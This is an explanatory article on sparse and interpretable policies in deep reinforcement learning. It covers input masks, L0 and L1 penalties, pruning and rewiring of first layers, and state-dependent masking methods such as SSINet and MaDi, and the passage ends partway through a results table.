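# Sparse and interpretable policies in deep reinforcement learning

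## What makes a policy sparse, and why sparsity is sought

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and collecting rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a simulated robot, and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and the next observation. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return, which training aims to maximize. The agent's policy is the part that turns an observation into an action. A policy is deterministic if it gives one action for each observation, and stochastic if it gives every action a probability. The state is the full condition of the environment and the observation is the part the agent receives, but much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably. In the formulas below, s stands for the policy's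 input.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights), adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Training shifts the weights a little at a time along the gradient, the direction in which the objective improves fastest. The resulting policy can play a game very well and still be hard to understand, because every pixel or sensor reading can influence every action through many weights. In a sparse policy, only a few inputs, terms or remembered situations determine each action. Researchers hope that this lets a person see why the agent acted.

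Four training algorithms recur in the experiments. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the return from each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts a stochastic policy directly and clips the objective to remove the incentive for moving the policy far in a single update, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains. SAC, as described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic), reuses old data, and rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied. TD3 trains a deterministic actor with two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counter the overestimation documented in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018).

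### Few inputs, few weights, few memories

Some decisions need very little of what the agent observes. Take a platform game in which the agent must reach a coin at the far right. Two screens can look entirely different and still call for the same move, and the coin's position plus the area around the agent is enough to settle it. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, use this case to introduce the sparse-dependent policy, one that satisfies

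π(s) = π(φ(s)),

where φ(s) is a small subset of the variables in s. The subset may change from step to step. Tasks differ in how far they allow this: in a dense maze the agent has to consider nearly everything before it moves, while in a game of quick reactions the immediate surroundings will usually do.

The equation requires the action to follow from the subset, but it doesn't limit what information is used to choose that subset. A rule that scans a hundred readings to decide which two to pass on satisfies the equation, even though the other ninety-eight also influence the action by affecting which two are chosen.

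An invented braking controller shows what removing inputs does to an explanation. It has five sensors: closing speed v towards the car ahead (in metres per second), gap d (in metres), road wetness w (0 to 1), brightness b (0 to 10) and cabin temperature c (in degrees Celsius). It brakes when

0.6v − 0.2d + 0.5w − 0.3b + 0.1c > 3.

With v = 10, d = 20, w = 1, b = 2 and c = 21, the sum is 6 − 4 + 0.5 − 0.6 + 2.1 = 4, so the car brakes. Fully explaining that one action requires listing all five contributions, including the odd effect of cabin temperature. At 11 degrees the sum would be exactly 3 and the car would not brake. Suppose we remove wetness, brightness and temperature and retrain the controller, so that it brakes when 0.6v − 0.2d > 1. The explanation is then just "closing at 10 metres per second with 20 metres left", and anyone can work out that at this speed the car brakes whenever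 the gap is under 25 metres. The simpler controller may not drive as well, since it may brake too late on a wet road. Removing inputs makes an even bigger difference to how easily a neural network can be explained, because the effect of each reading can depend on all the others. Five sensors with ten levels each have 100,000 combinations of readings, while two have only 100, which fit on a printed chart.

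The shorter controller has input sparsity. Weight sparsity, where most of a network's weights are zero, does not imply input sparsity. Suppose 500 weights connect the five sensors to 100 units in the first layer. If 450 of those weights are set to zero, spread evenly across the sensors, each sensor keeps ten nonzero weights and still influences the brake. A sensor drops out only when all 100 of its weights are zero, which some pruning methods achieve. Horsch and colleagues observe that most earlier work on sparsity in reinforcement learning aimed for smaller models and faster learning, so a "sparse" network in that literature may be no easier to explain.

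A policy can also be sparse in its use of stored experiences. It keeps past states, perhaps with their actions or values, and computes each new action from the few that most resemble the present state. Those few serve as precedents that explain the action. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) likens this kind of explanation to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. Such a policy need not be sparse in its inputs, since it may compare whole observations.

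Most methods that select inputs multiply them by a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1. A fixed mask keeps the same inputs in every situation, while a state-dependent mask can change which inputs it keeps at each step. With a state-dependent mask, the policy becomes π(M(s) ⊙ s), where M(s) is the mask and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the braking example, such a mask could keep the wetness sensor in rain and drop it on a dry road. A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, and a zero removes the input's value completely. A soft mask can also contain values in between, such as 0.1, but multiplying a reading by 0.1 removes very little information because the network can multiply it by ten in the next layer.

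Some similar terms have other meanings. Sparse rewards are so rare that an agent may struggle to find even the first one, as some agents did in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020). The action masks in that paper rule out illegal moves by replacing their scores with a huge negative number. If one of four equally likely actions is illegal, the probability of each of the other three rises from 0.25 to 0.33. StateMask (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) masks time steps rather than inputs. A second network replaces a trained agent's action with a random one wherever that leaves the total reward about the same, and the steps it leaves alone count as critical.

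### How training selects the inputs

The aim is easy to write down. Give each of n inputs a gate z, equal to 1 if the policy reads that input and 0 if not, and minimise

task loss + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ),

where the task loss falls as the return rises and λ sets the price of one more input. The sum in brackets is the L0 count, the number of nonzero entries.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of nonzero weights. Changing a weight from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the count the same, since it changes only when a weight becomes zero or stops being zero. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't be used to choose which input to drop. Trying every subset of inputs would work for five sensors, which have 32 subsets, but a hundred inputs have about 10³⁰. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) is motivated by these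 two problems.

An older way around them is the L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights. That sum has a slope that training can follow, and the pressure towards zero stays constant as a weight shrinks, so weak weights can reach zero. But the same pressure also shrinks the weights worth keeping. In the braking controller, an L1 penalty might remove cabin temperature, but it would also weaken the response to the gap. In a network with several layers, penalizing only the first layer can lead training to shrink that layer's weights and enlarge the next layer's to compensate.

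The L0 count has no such side effect, and random gates make it trainable. If each gate is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the expected number of open gates is the sum of the p's, which is differentiable. The task loss is harder to differentiate because it depends on the sampled gate values. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) explains that a hard binary output has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so no gradient passes through it. One remedy is to treat the gates like actions, sampling them, measuring the resulting loss, and making the settings that did well more probable. This gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average but very noisy. The straight-through estimator, which the paper also describes, is cruder. It uses the hard gate in the forward pass, then passes the gradient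 back as though the rounding had never happened. The gradient is biased, but the method takes little compute and keeps the gate at exactly 0 or 1.

Gumbel-Softmax replaces the flip with something smooth. To sample exactly from options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, one can add random noise of a particular shape (Gumbel noise, g = −log(−log u), with u uniform between 0 and 1) to each log pᵢ and take the largest. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, swap "take the largest" for a graded version:

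yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

*The Concrete Distribution* (2016) arrived at the same construction independently. For a gate with only two options, keep and drop, it reduces to

z = σ((log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u)))/τ),

where σ is the S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature τ controls how close z comes to a real coin flip. With p = 0.8 and a draw of u = 0.3, the gate is about 0.63 at τ = 1 and 0.995 at τ = 0.1. Low temperatures give nearly hard gates and erratic gradients, high ones give steady gradients and blurred gates, so Jang and colleagues start high and cool down. They also offer a straight-through version, which rounds on the way forward and uses the smooth value on the way back. Horsch and colleagues train their hard masks with it.

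Louizos and colleagues get exact zeros differently, by stretching the smooth gate's range slightly, for instance to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and clipping the values to between 0 and 1. Gates can then be exactly 0 or 1 during training, while values in between still carry a gradient. The penalty is the probability that a gate is above zero. One gate can control all the weights leaving an input, so the method can make inputs sparse as well as weights. The noise is removed after training, but a gate may well settle at 0.6, so the mask can still be soft.

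*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists one reason interpretability is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning: an agent collects its data by acting, whereas supervised data exist before training starts. As a result, if the gate on an input closes early, the agent may never reach the situations in which that input would have mattered.

### Reasons for wanting it

The most direct reason to seek a sparse policy is that each of its actions can be explained briefly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) links the value of sparsity to the fact that people can attend to only about seven items at once, give or take two, and adds that sparsity helps in some domains and not in others. Lipton's stricter standard, simulatability, requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through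 the whole calculation in reasonable time. A short list of inputs is not enough to meet that standard, since a large network that reads only two sensors is still too complex to calculate by hand, although a chart of its behaviour may be just as useful.

People also want to check a policy before they deploy it. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a main motive and link it to the hope of catching policies that rely on spurious features, which are cues that happened to go with reward in training but have no bearing on the task. The cabin temperature above is a spurious feature. Lipton describes a real example from supervised learning, in which a model of pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If hospitals had used the model to decide who needs care first,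 those patients would have lost that treatment. A cue like this is harder to overlook when a policy has few inputs.

Sparsity may also help a policy perform better in situations it was not trained on, because a policy that cannot use irrelevant detail cannot overfit to it. This last benefit does not depend on a person reading the policy. Horsch and colleagues seek sparsity for this reason and test the idea on video games.

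The right kind of mask depends on why sparsity is sought. A state-dependent mask can explain each action with a few inputs but still use every input over an episode, so someone checking the braking controller in advance would still face 100,000 combinations. A fixed mask reduces the number of cases to check, but it has to keep any input that matters even once. If the goal is good behaviour in new situations, a soft mask may work well even if nobody can interpret it.

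### Built in, or added afterwards

Sparse policies are an approach to interpretability, which Glanois and colleagues distinguish from explainability. They call a model interpretable if a person can understand the model itself, and use "explainability" for procedures, usually applied after training, that help explain a model from outside.

Rudin argues for building interpretability into the model instead of explaining the model afterward. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model computes them. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce the predictions quite well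 even though the model does not use race. Lipton reports a similar problem in reinforcement learning. Researchers trained a second model to put an agent's strategy into words by imitating the explanations of human players, and the second model's explanations can sound plausible whether or not they describe the agent.

The main argument for explaining an agent after training is that doing so preserves its performance. Lipton points out that an opaque model can be interpreted afterwards without losing accuracy, and *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) argues that retraining an agent to make it explainable may damage the agent one wanted to understand. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The evidence for her view is strongest on tabular data with meaningful features. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, for example, the algorithms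 differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. An agent that plays from raw pixels starts without such features, so this result does not automatically apply to it.

Part of Rudin's criticism also applies to sparse policies. An image classifier's heat maps can be nearly identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", because they show which pixels matter but not how the network uses them. A mask on a policy's inputs likewise doesn't show how the policy uses those inputs, even when the mask is hard and built in.

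Distillation trains a simple policy to copy the actions of a complex one. If the copy replaces the original, people can read the policy that acts, but Rudin's objection applies in full if the original keeps acting and the copy is used only to explain it.

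## Removing inputs for good by pruning and rewiring the first layer

Researchers were selecting inputs for reinforcement-learning agents well before deep networks became common. Much of that work used linear value functions, which estimate the return from taking action a in state s as

Q(s, a) ≈ w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₙφₙ(s, a).

Each feature φᵢ is a number that the designer derives from the state and the action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Each feature has exactly one weight, so setting that weight to zero removes the feature from every decision.

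The usual tool was the L1 penalty, but it is awkward to use in reinforcement learning. Geist, Scherrer and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Dantzig Selector Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* that least-squares temporal difference learning, a popular way to fit the weights, differs from ordinary regression because its targets depend on the weights being fitted. Each target is the observed reward plus the estimate for the next state, which is computed from those same weights. Penalizing the weights therefore shifts the targets too, and some L1 methods need extra assumptions to work. More recent work on the linear case, including *Nonconvex Regularization for Feature Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Non-Convex Sparse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Monotone Inclusions* (2026), uses nonconvex penalties, which can shrink large weights less than L1 does.

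In a neural network, removing an input means removing all of its first-layer weights, often 256 of them. Pruning deletes weights after training, and rewiring moves them during training. Most of these methods act on individual weights, so they remove whole inputs only as a side effect.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Iterative magnitude pruning first trains a network in full and keeps its best version. It then deletes the 20% of weights closest to zero, comparing weights across all layers, and resets the rest to the values they had before training. The next round trains and prunes this smaller network. About 11% of the weights remain after ten rounds, and about 1% after twenty. Frankle and Carbin used this procedure on supervised networks to support their lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small one, the "winning ticket", that can train about as well on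 its own.

There was reason to doubt that this would carry over to agents, because the procedure removes weights that are small at the end of training, and some of them may have been essential earlier, while the agent was still exploring. *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler, 2021) therefore compared agents that learned from reward with networks that learned the same tasks by copying a trained expert's action probabilities. Both could lose many weights without harm, but the agents' return began to fall at a lower sparsity. The copies do not have to explore, their data do not shift as they improve, and the expert gives them a clearer signal than reward does, but the experiment does not separate these causes. The result favors pruning a distilled copy of a dense agent to get the sparsest possible network.

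A winning ticket combines a mask, which records the surviving weights, with the starting values of those weights. To test how much each contributes, Vischer and colleagues kept the mask but shuffled the starting values within each layer. Most fully connected networks performed nearly as well as before. When they also shuffled the mask, preserving only the number of weights in each layer, performance broke down at much lower sparsity. In the copying experiments, a completely random mask with fresh starting values did worse still. Most of the benefit therefore comes from where the connections are. Starting values mattered more in convolutional networks, the kind the Atari agents used, which slide small filters across an image.

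### Which inputs survive

Since most of the benefit comes from the mask, Vischer and colleagues examined which first-layer connections it keeps. In one task, a maze game, the agent collects coins while avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. The observation has 1,200 binary inputs, one for each type of object at each position. Pruning deleted every connection from the inputs that represent enemies in places they cannot go. A new, dense network that received only the surviving inputs learned the game as quickly as one that received them all. This is a strong test because the deleted inputs cannot reach the new network. But the maze has the same layout in every episode. If its walls moved, the policy could not detect enemies in the new corridors.

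MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a small grid, gave masks that a player can make sense of:

- In Freeway, where the agent crosses a road, pruning hit the inputs for the slowest car hardest. The ones that survived show the car only where it is close enough to require a reaction.
- In Space Invaders, the inputs for enemy bullets survived only where a bullet is one step from hitting the agent.
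- In Breakout, the bottom row of the ball inputs disappeared, because the game is already over when the ball gets there.

These masks apply to fully connected networks. A convolutional network uses the same few weights at every position, so deleting a weight cannot remove an individual pixel from the input.

Pruning can remove inputs from the simulated robots too, although they have far fewer and none is obviously useless. With about 10% of the weights left, the two-legged Walker2D trained to full performance on 11 of its 22 inputs, while the four-legged Ant needed 22 of 28. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, pruning removed every input that encodes the links' angles and kept only their two angular velocities. These are enough because the agent can build up the swing by pushing in time with the motion.

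Which inputs disappear also depends on how the weights are initialized, which has nothing to do with the task. Kaiming initialization, a common method, gives a layer with n inputs starting weights proportional in size to 1/√n. Suppose the first hidden layer has 128 units. With 1,200 inputs, the first layer's weights start at about a third the size of the next layer's. With four inputs, they start almost six times larger. Because the pruning step compares weights across all layers, it removes first-layer weights early in the network with 1,200 inputs and late in the one with four. Vischer and colleagues found that in the small control tasks, dividing the first layer's starting weights by ten made the unneeded inputs stand out after a few rounds. A much larger reduction led to overly aggressive pruning of that layer. Xavier initialization, another common method, did not show this bias.

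Magnitude is also an imperfect guide to importance because it depends on the units of the input. If the braking controller measured its gap in centimetres instead of metres, the weight on the gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.002 without changing any decisions. A rule that deletes the smallest weights would then remove the gap sensor first. Putting all inputs on a common scale before training reduces this problem.

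### Does Cart-Pole need only two inputs?

In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The four inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Pruning removed both cart inputs, and agents trained successfully on the two pole inputs alone. Vischer and colleagues explain this by Newton's laws, which are the same for a cart at rest and a cart moving at constant speed, so the cart inputs add no information about how the pole will move.

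A policy that reads only the pole can steady it, but an episode also ends when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, according to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of a standard version of the task. Such a policy gives the same push to a cart in the middle and to one about to run off the edge. Because the track has no friction, any speed the cart still has once the pole is steady carries it on towards the end of the track.

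The policy can still get a perfect score with these two inputs because the episodes are short. The cart starts within 0.05 units of the middle, with a velocity between −0.05 and 0.05, and the episode stops after 500 steps, or 200 in the older version. Over 500 steps the cart stays on the track if its average drift is below about 0.005 units per step. The mask therefore does not show that the cart's position is unimportant, because in a long enough episode the cart would drift off the track.

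This is a general risk with masks that training selects. They show which inputs were enough to earn the return under the training conditions, including conditions a reader may overlook, such as episode length or maze layout.

### Rewiring during training

Iterative pruning is slow because each round is a complete training run. Vischer and colleagues used 20 to 30 rounds, which took about two hours for Cart-Pole and five days for Atari games. Dynamic sparse training needs only one run. The network starts sparse and stays equally sparse while the training program keeps moving its connections to better places.

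Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to make agents ignore useless inputs. Their method changes only the first layer of the actor and the critics:

1. Before training, delete 80% of the first-layer weights at random.
2. Train with SAC or TD3 for 1,000 steps.
3. Delete the 5% of the remaining first-layer weights that are closest to zero.
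4. Add the same number of connections in random places, each with a weight of zero, and go back to step 2.

A new connection to a useful input tends to receive gradients of the same sign, so its weight grows. If the input is useless, the sign keeps changing, so the weight stays small and the method soon deletes the connection.

To test this, Grooten and colleagues added inputs of pure random noise to four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They did not tell the agent which inputs were real. If noise makes up a fraction f of all inputs and the robot has d real ones, the policy receives d/(1 − f) inputs. Humanoid, a two-legged robot with 376 real inputs, has 3,760 in total at 90% noise and 37,600 at 99%.

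With 90% noise on Humanoid, standard TD3 averaged a return of 817, while TD3 with noise filtering averaged 4,968, slightly above the roughly 4,500 that standard SAC reached without any noise. The dense network coped with 90% noise much better on HalfCheetah, which has only 17 real inputs. It averaged 9,453 there, compared with 11,086 with filtering. At the highest noise levels, even the filtered agents struggled on Humanoid.

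Part of the gain comes from having fewer connections to noise. A version that kept its random 80% sparse layer unchanged during training also beat the dense network on Humanoid, but did much worse than the version that rewired. This supports what Grooten and colleagues call the adaptability hypothesis, that moving sparse connections improves a network faster than adjusting every weight in a dense layer.

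They also made the noise harder to ignore. Filtering held up well against louder noise. On HalfCheetah, with noise making up 90% of the inputs, filtered SAC at 16 times the normal noise amplitude did about as well as standard SAC at the normal amplitude. When the noise imitated the distribution of the robot's real readings, returns dropped considerably, but the filtered agents still did better than the standard ones.

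The method was much less robust when the noise was not centered on zero. With 98% noise inputs on HalfCheetah, filtered SAC scored 9,250 with noise centered on 0, 5,642 with noise centered on 1, and 637 with noise centered on 4. Standard SAC scored 6,124, 3,744 and −35 in the same settings. On average, a noise input centered on 4 shifts a unit's sum by four times the input's weight, while one centered on zero doesn't shift it. The headline results therefore come from a favorable case, since real sensor readings seldom center on zero unless rescaled.

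### Sparse weights, but few unused inputs

The first layer in these experiments has 256 units, so each input would have 256 connections if the layer were dense. At 80% sparsity, each input starts with about 51 (0.2 × 256). The chance that a given input starts with none is 0.8²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10²⁵, so the layer starts with weight sparsity but not input sparsity.

Training reduces this problem but does not remove it. Grooten and colleagues counted connections over time and found that real inputs gained them while noise inputs lost them. Some of HalfCheetah's 17 real inputs ended with fewer than they had at the start, though, which suggests that the robot does not need all of them. But the method adds as many connections as it deletes, so the total cannot fall. For HalfCheetah with 90% noise, the policy has 170 inputs and 170 × 256 × 0.2 = 8,704 connections. Even if all 17 real inputs were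 connected to every unit, they would use only 4,352, leaving an average of about 28 connections for each noise input. The method also places new connections at random, so it keeps reconnecting noise inputs, which far outnumber the real ones.

Many of these connections have weights near zero, so the filter can work well for control without giving a definite list of the inputs the policy uses. Getting that list would require choosing a cutoff, deleting every input below it and retraining, much as Vischer and colleagues did with their surviving inputs.

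Grooten and colleagues see the leftover connections as useful. In another experiment, they shuffled the order of all inputs every million steps, so that real readings arrived where noise had been. Filtered agents recovered faster than dense ones, and the spare connections may have helped them find the real inputs again. A layer that had permanently removed the noise inputs would have had no connections there to start from. An agent that must cope with changing sensors therefore has a reason to keep these connections, even though they make its policy harder to explain.

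### The unused inputs of Ant

Random regrowth wastes many attempts, so *RLx2* (Tan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) adds connections where the gradient of the loss is largest, because a new weight there would reduce the loss fastest. It still deletes the weights closest to zero. The gradient depends on the critic's value estimates, which can be poor when the critic is sparse, so connections may grow in the wrong places. RLx2 therefore counts several steps of observed rewards before it uses the critic's estimate, and discards old data once the policy has changed too much. With TD3 on four simulated robots, it removed 90 to 98% of the actor's weights and kept nearly all of the dense network's return.

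Tan and colleagues mainly aimed to save computation, but they also looked at which inputs the finished network used. Ant-v3, the MuJoCo version of the four-legged robot, has 111 inputs, compared with 28 in the version that Vischer and colleagues pruned. Nearly all connections led to the first 27 inputs. Tan and colleagues conclude that the method adaptively drops redundant inputs.

A less impressive explanation is that the last 84 of these 111 inputs always read zero with version 2.0 of the simulator, as reported in the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*. These inputs should report the forces on the robot's body parts. Gymnasium's *Ant* documentation includes a warning about the same fault and lists the positions and velocities that make up the other 27 inputs. The split between used and unused inputs falls exactly between those 27 and the 84 that read zero.

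RLx2 was almost bound to disconnect inputs that always read zero. The gradient for a weight is the input's value multiplied by the gradient at the receiving unit, so it is zero for these inputs, and the growth rule ranks their connections last every time. If the experiments ran on the affected version, as the match suggests, RLx2 found 84 dead sensors. This shows that the growth rule works as intended, but anyone could have found the same sensors by looking at the recorded observations. It is weak evidence that RLx2 can identify inputs that vary but don't matter. The noise experiments are better evidence, because random noise inputs vary. Their baselines still need careful interpretation, since Grooten and colleagues mention that the contact-force inputs of their Humanoid also always read zero.

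### Fixed patterns and learned input scales

Pruning and rewiring both search for a good pattern of connections. In *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025) instead fixed the pattern before training to test how much the choice of pattern matters. Their DQN agents played the MinAtar versions of Breakout and Space Invaders with 91% of the first-layer weights missing. In most patterns, each hidden unit received 36 of the 400 inputs in Breakout, or 54 of the 600 in Space Invaders. These inputs were chosen at random, because they were neighbors on the screen, or because they had helped to predict one particular input's future values. For a fourth pattern, they trained a dense network with an L1 penalty and deleted all weights of below-average magnitude, so the number of inputs per unit could vary.

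With trained weights, the pattern that connects neighboring pixels did worst in both games, although one would expect it to do best when a ball or a bullet moves one square at a time. The prediction-based pattern nearly matched the dense network in Breakout, with average returns of about 10 and 11, but did worse than random connections in Space Invaders. Only the L1 pattern was statistically indistinguishable from the dense network in both games.

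The ranking changed when Davelouis and colleagues froze the first layer at its random starting values and trained only the output layer. Neighboring pixels were now the best choice in Space Invaders, ahead of the dense network, but still the worst in Breakout. The L1 pattern lost its advantage and did no better than random connections in either game. This limits the earlier finding that the mask matters more than the starting weights. Vischer and colleagues trained the network after shuffling its starting weights, and a mask selected for trained weights may help little if the weights cannot adapt to it.

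None of this makes the policy's inputs sparse. With random connections in Breakout, each input feeds about 144 of the 1,600 hidden units, so the action still depends on nearly the whole screen, even though a person could list the 36 pixels that feed any one unit.

McKee (2025), in *A Method of Selective Attention for Reservoir Based Agents*, leaves the connections alone and learns a scale for each input. The agent's memory is a recurrent network with fixed random weights (a "reservoir"), so training cannot weaken a useless input inside it and has to do so beforehand. The task was a bandit problem, where the agent learns by trial which option pays best, with 32 or 64 noise inputs added. The simplest filter multiplies each input by a learned number, and a small penalty on the average scale pushes useless inputs down. It halved the number of training episodes compared with using no filter. McKee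 then calculated the scales in a more roundabout way, as

m = 0.25 + 4.75 · σ(Wu + b),

where u is a list of random numbers, at least four times as long as the input, that never changes. Training adjusts W and b. This halved the number of episodes again, for a fourfold speedup overall.

Because u is constant, Wu + b is one constant per input, so the larger filter cannot express any scale that the simple one cannot. McKee suggests that the extra parameters create many equivalent solutions, so one is likely to lie near the starting point. A higher effective learning rate might also explain the speedup. In plain gradient descent, a step that changes b by some amount changes Wu by that amount times the sum of the squared entries of u. With 128 random numbers, that sum is about 128, so the larger filter changes about 129 times as fast as the simple one. McKee does not report a run of the simple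 filter with a higher learning rate, which would show whether the extra parameters matter for any other reason.

The filter speeds up learning and gives a rough ranking of the inputs, but it never removes any of them. Under the formula, its values run from 0.25 to 5, so even the most strongly suppressed input reaches the policy at a quarter of its original size.

McKee first let the scales depend on the agent's memory, so that they could change from one step to the next, but they settled at nearly constant values. The noise inputs in this task are useless at every step, so the agent had nothing to gain from varying the scales, and a fixed mask is enough for tasks like this one. McKee notes that most familiar test tasks may have the same limitation.

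## Masks that choose inputs anew at each step

Unlike McKee's noise inputs, the pixels of a camera image can matter at one step and not at the next. A pixel that shows the edge of the road now may show grass a second later, so a fixed mask would have to keep nearly the whole picture. The usual solution is to train a second network, M, to compute a mask from each state s, so that the policy acts on M(s) ⊙ s.

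For an image, the mask has one number per pixel, which multiplies the pixel's red, green and blue values. Low numbers darken the pixel, and 0 turns it black. The result is still an image, so a person can see exactly what the policy receives.

The hard part is making the mask small. A mask of all ones discards no information, so a loss that measures only how well the policy acts does little to make M hide inputs. The methods below differ mainly in what they add to make the mask smaller.

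### SSINet: a mask fitted to a finished agent

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, add the mask after training. They first train an agent in the ordinary way and record 50,000 of its observations and actions. They then freeze the agent and train a masking network, SSINet, to minimize

½‖π(m ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α‖m‖₁,

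where m is the mask for observation s. The first term is small when the agent acts on the masked image as it does on the full one. The second adds up the mask's values, and α sets the price of keeping them high. SSINet reuses the agent's own image-processing layers and learns only how to turn their output into a full-size mask.

The penalty can be the same for a mask that keeps a few pixels at full brightness and one that dims every pixel. On an 84 × 84 game screen, it is about 706α whether the mask keeps a tenth of the pixels at 1 and removes the rest or dims every pixel to 0.1. The first term has to distinguish the two masks, and it can because the agent is frozen. A network trained on normal screens will probably act differently when the screen is a tenth as bright, and it cannot adjust its weights to compensate.

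Multiplying by a mask also has no effect on black pixels, because their value is already zero. In the Atari game Tennis, the feature that matters is black, so SSINet could mask it out without changing the policy's input. Shi and colleagues solved this by adding a small value to every pixel.

The main test used Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent steers from a camera image and earns reward for staying near the center of its lane. The agent trained on one map and drove on that map and nine others. The masks mostly kept the white edge line and the dashed yellow center line. With the mask, the agent earned a higher average return on nine of the ten maps.

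Shi and colleagues conclude that the mask filters out irrelevant background, which seems right. But if hiding the scenery makes the car drive better, the scenery was affecting the unmasked agent's steering. The mask leaves out that influence, so it is an incomplete explanation of the original agent.

An experiment in Atari games compared SSINet's masks with masks from two standard ways of making saliency maps, which show how much each pixel affects a network's output. One blurs parts of the image and measures the change in output, and the other uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. New agents then learned to play from only the pixels that a mask kept. In the racing game Enduro, they averaged 2,755 points with SSINet's masks, 1,741 with the blurring method's and 820 with the gradient method's. The order was the same in Seaquest and Space Invaders. The comparison includes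 no agents trained on the full screen, so it doesn't show how masking itself affects the score.

The choice of α matters a good deal. Shi and colleagues marked the two lane lines by hand and trained several masks for the same agent with different values of α. On each of four maps, the share of background that a mask removed explained less than 9% of the variation in return, the share of the lines that it kept explained 27 to 55%, and the product of the two shares explained 50 to 76%. A mask therefore has to both remove the background and keep the lines, but the loss can't be used to find the α that achieves this, so someone has to try several values and judge the results.

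On two of the unfamiliar maps, the mask moved from the edge line to the grass and a lake at a bend, and the car got stuck. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the agent's attention. But SSINet had not trained on those maps either, so the error could be in the mask rather than in the agent's attention. Horsch and colleagues have since noted that masking networks generalize rather weakly.

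### Saliency-guided Q-networks: a fixed quota of pixels

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, use masks while the agent is still learning. Their method computes a saliency map for the critic's estimate Q(s, a) and turns it into a hard mask m that keeps a preset share of the pixels, those with the highest values. It then adds a consistency term to the critic's loss:

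(Q(s, a) − Q(m ⊙ s, a))².

An extra part of the network learns to predict the mask from an altered version of the image. This encourages the shared layers to keep information about where the important pixels are, even when the colors or background change.

The mask is small because the designer sets its size. The trained agent does not use the mask and acts on the complete image. The consistency term makes the critic's estimate depend mainly on the chosen pixels, but the other pixels can still change the action. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the first saliency maps are reasonably good. If the critic starts out relying on the background, the consistency term could reinforce the mistake.

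### MaDi: a mask learned from reward

In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024) return to masking the input before the agent sees it, and they train the masker without an expert or a quota. The masker has three convolutional layers and about 10,000 weights, which adds 0.2% to the size of a SAC agent. It processes each video frame separately and produces a soft mask. They also tried hard masks, which were more difficult to train.

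The masker learns from the critic's loss, the squared gap between the critic's estimate of the return and a target computed from the observed reward. Hiding a pixel that is useful to the critic widens this gap, so the loss discourages it. But the loss has no term that favors a small mask, and hiding a useless pixel doesn't reduce the loss if that pixel looks the same in every episode.

MaDi therefore relies on data augmentation, which alters the training images. It builds on SVEA, a version of SAC that trains the critic on both clean and altered frames. Each altered frame is an equal blend of the original and a random photograph. The photograph changes every time the agent reuses a frame, but the correct estimate stays the same, so background pixels now add error that the masker can reduce by darkening them.

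Grooten and colleagues trained agents against plain backgrounds on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged robot walk, then tested the agents with videos playing behind the robot. In the hard version, the videos also replaced the ground. A further test changed the camera angle and the robot's color as well. The baselines included DrQ, which shifts training images by a few pixels, and saliency-guided Q-networks, set to keep 5% of the pixels for large robots and 2% for small ones. The table gives average returns over the six tasks.

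| Method | Plain background | Easy videos | Hard videos | Videos, camera and color changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 642 | 563 | 175 | 195 |
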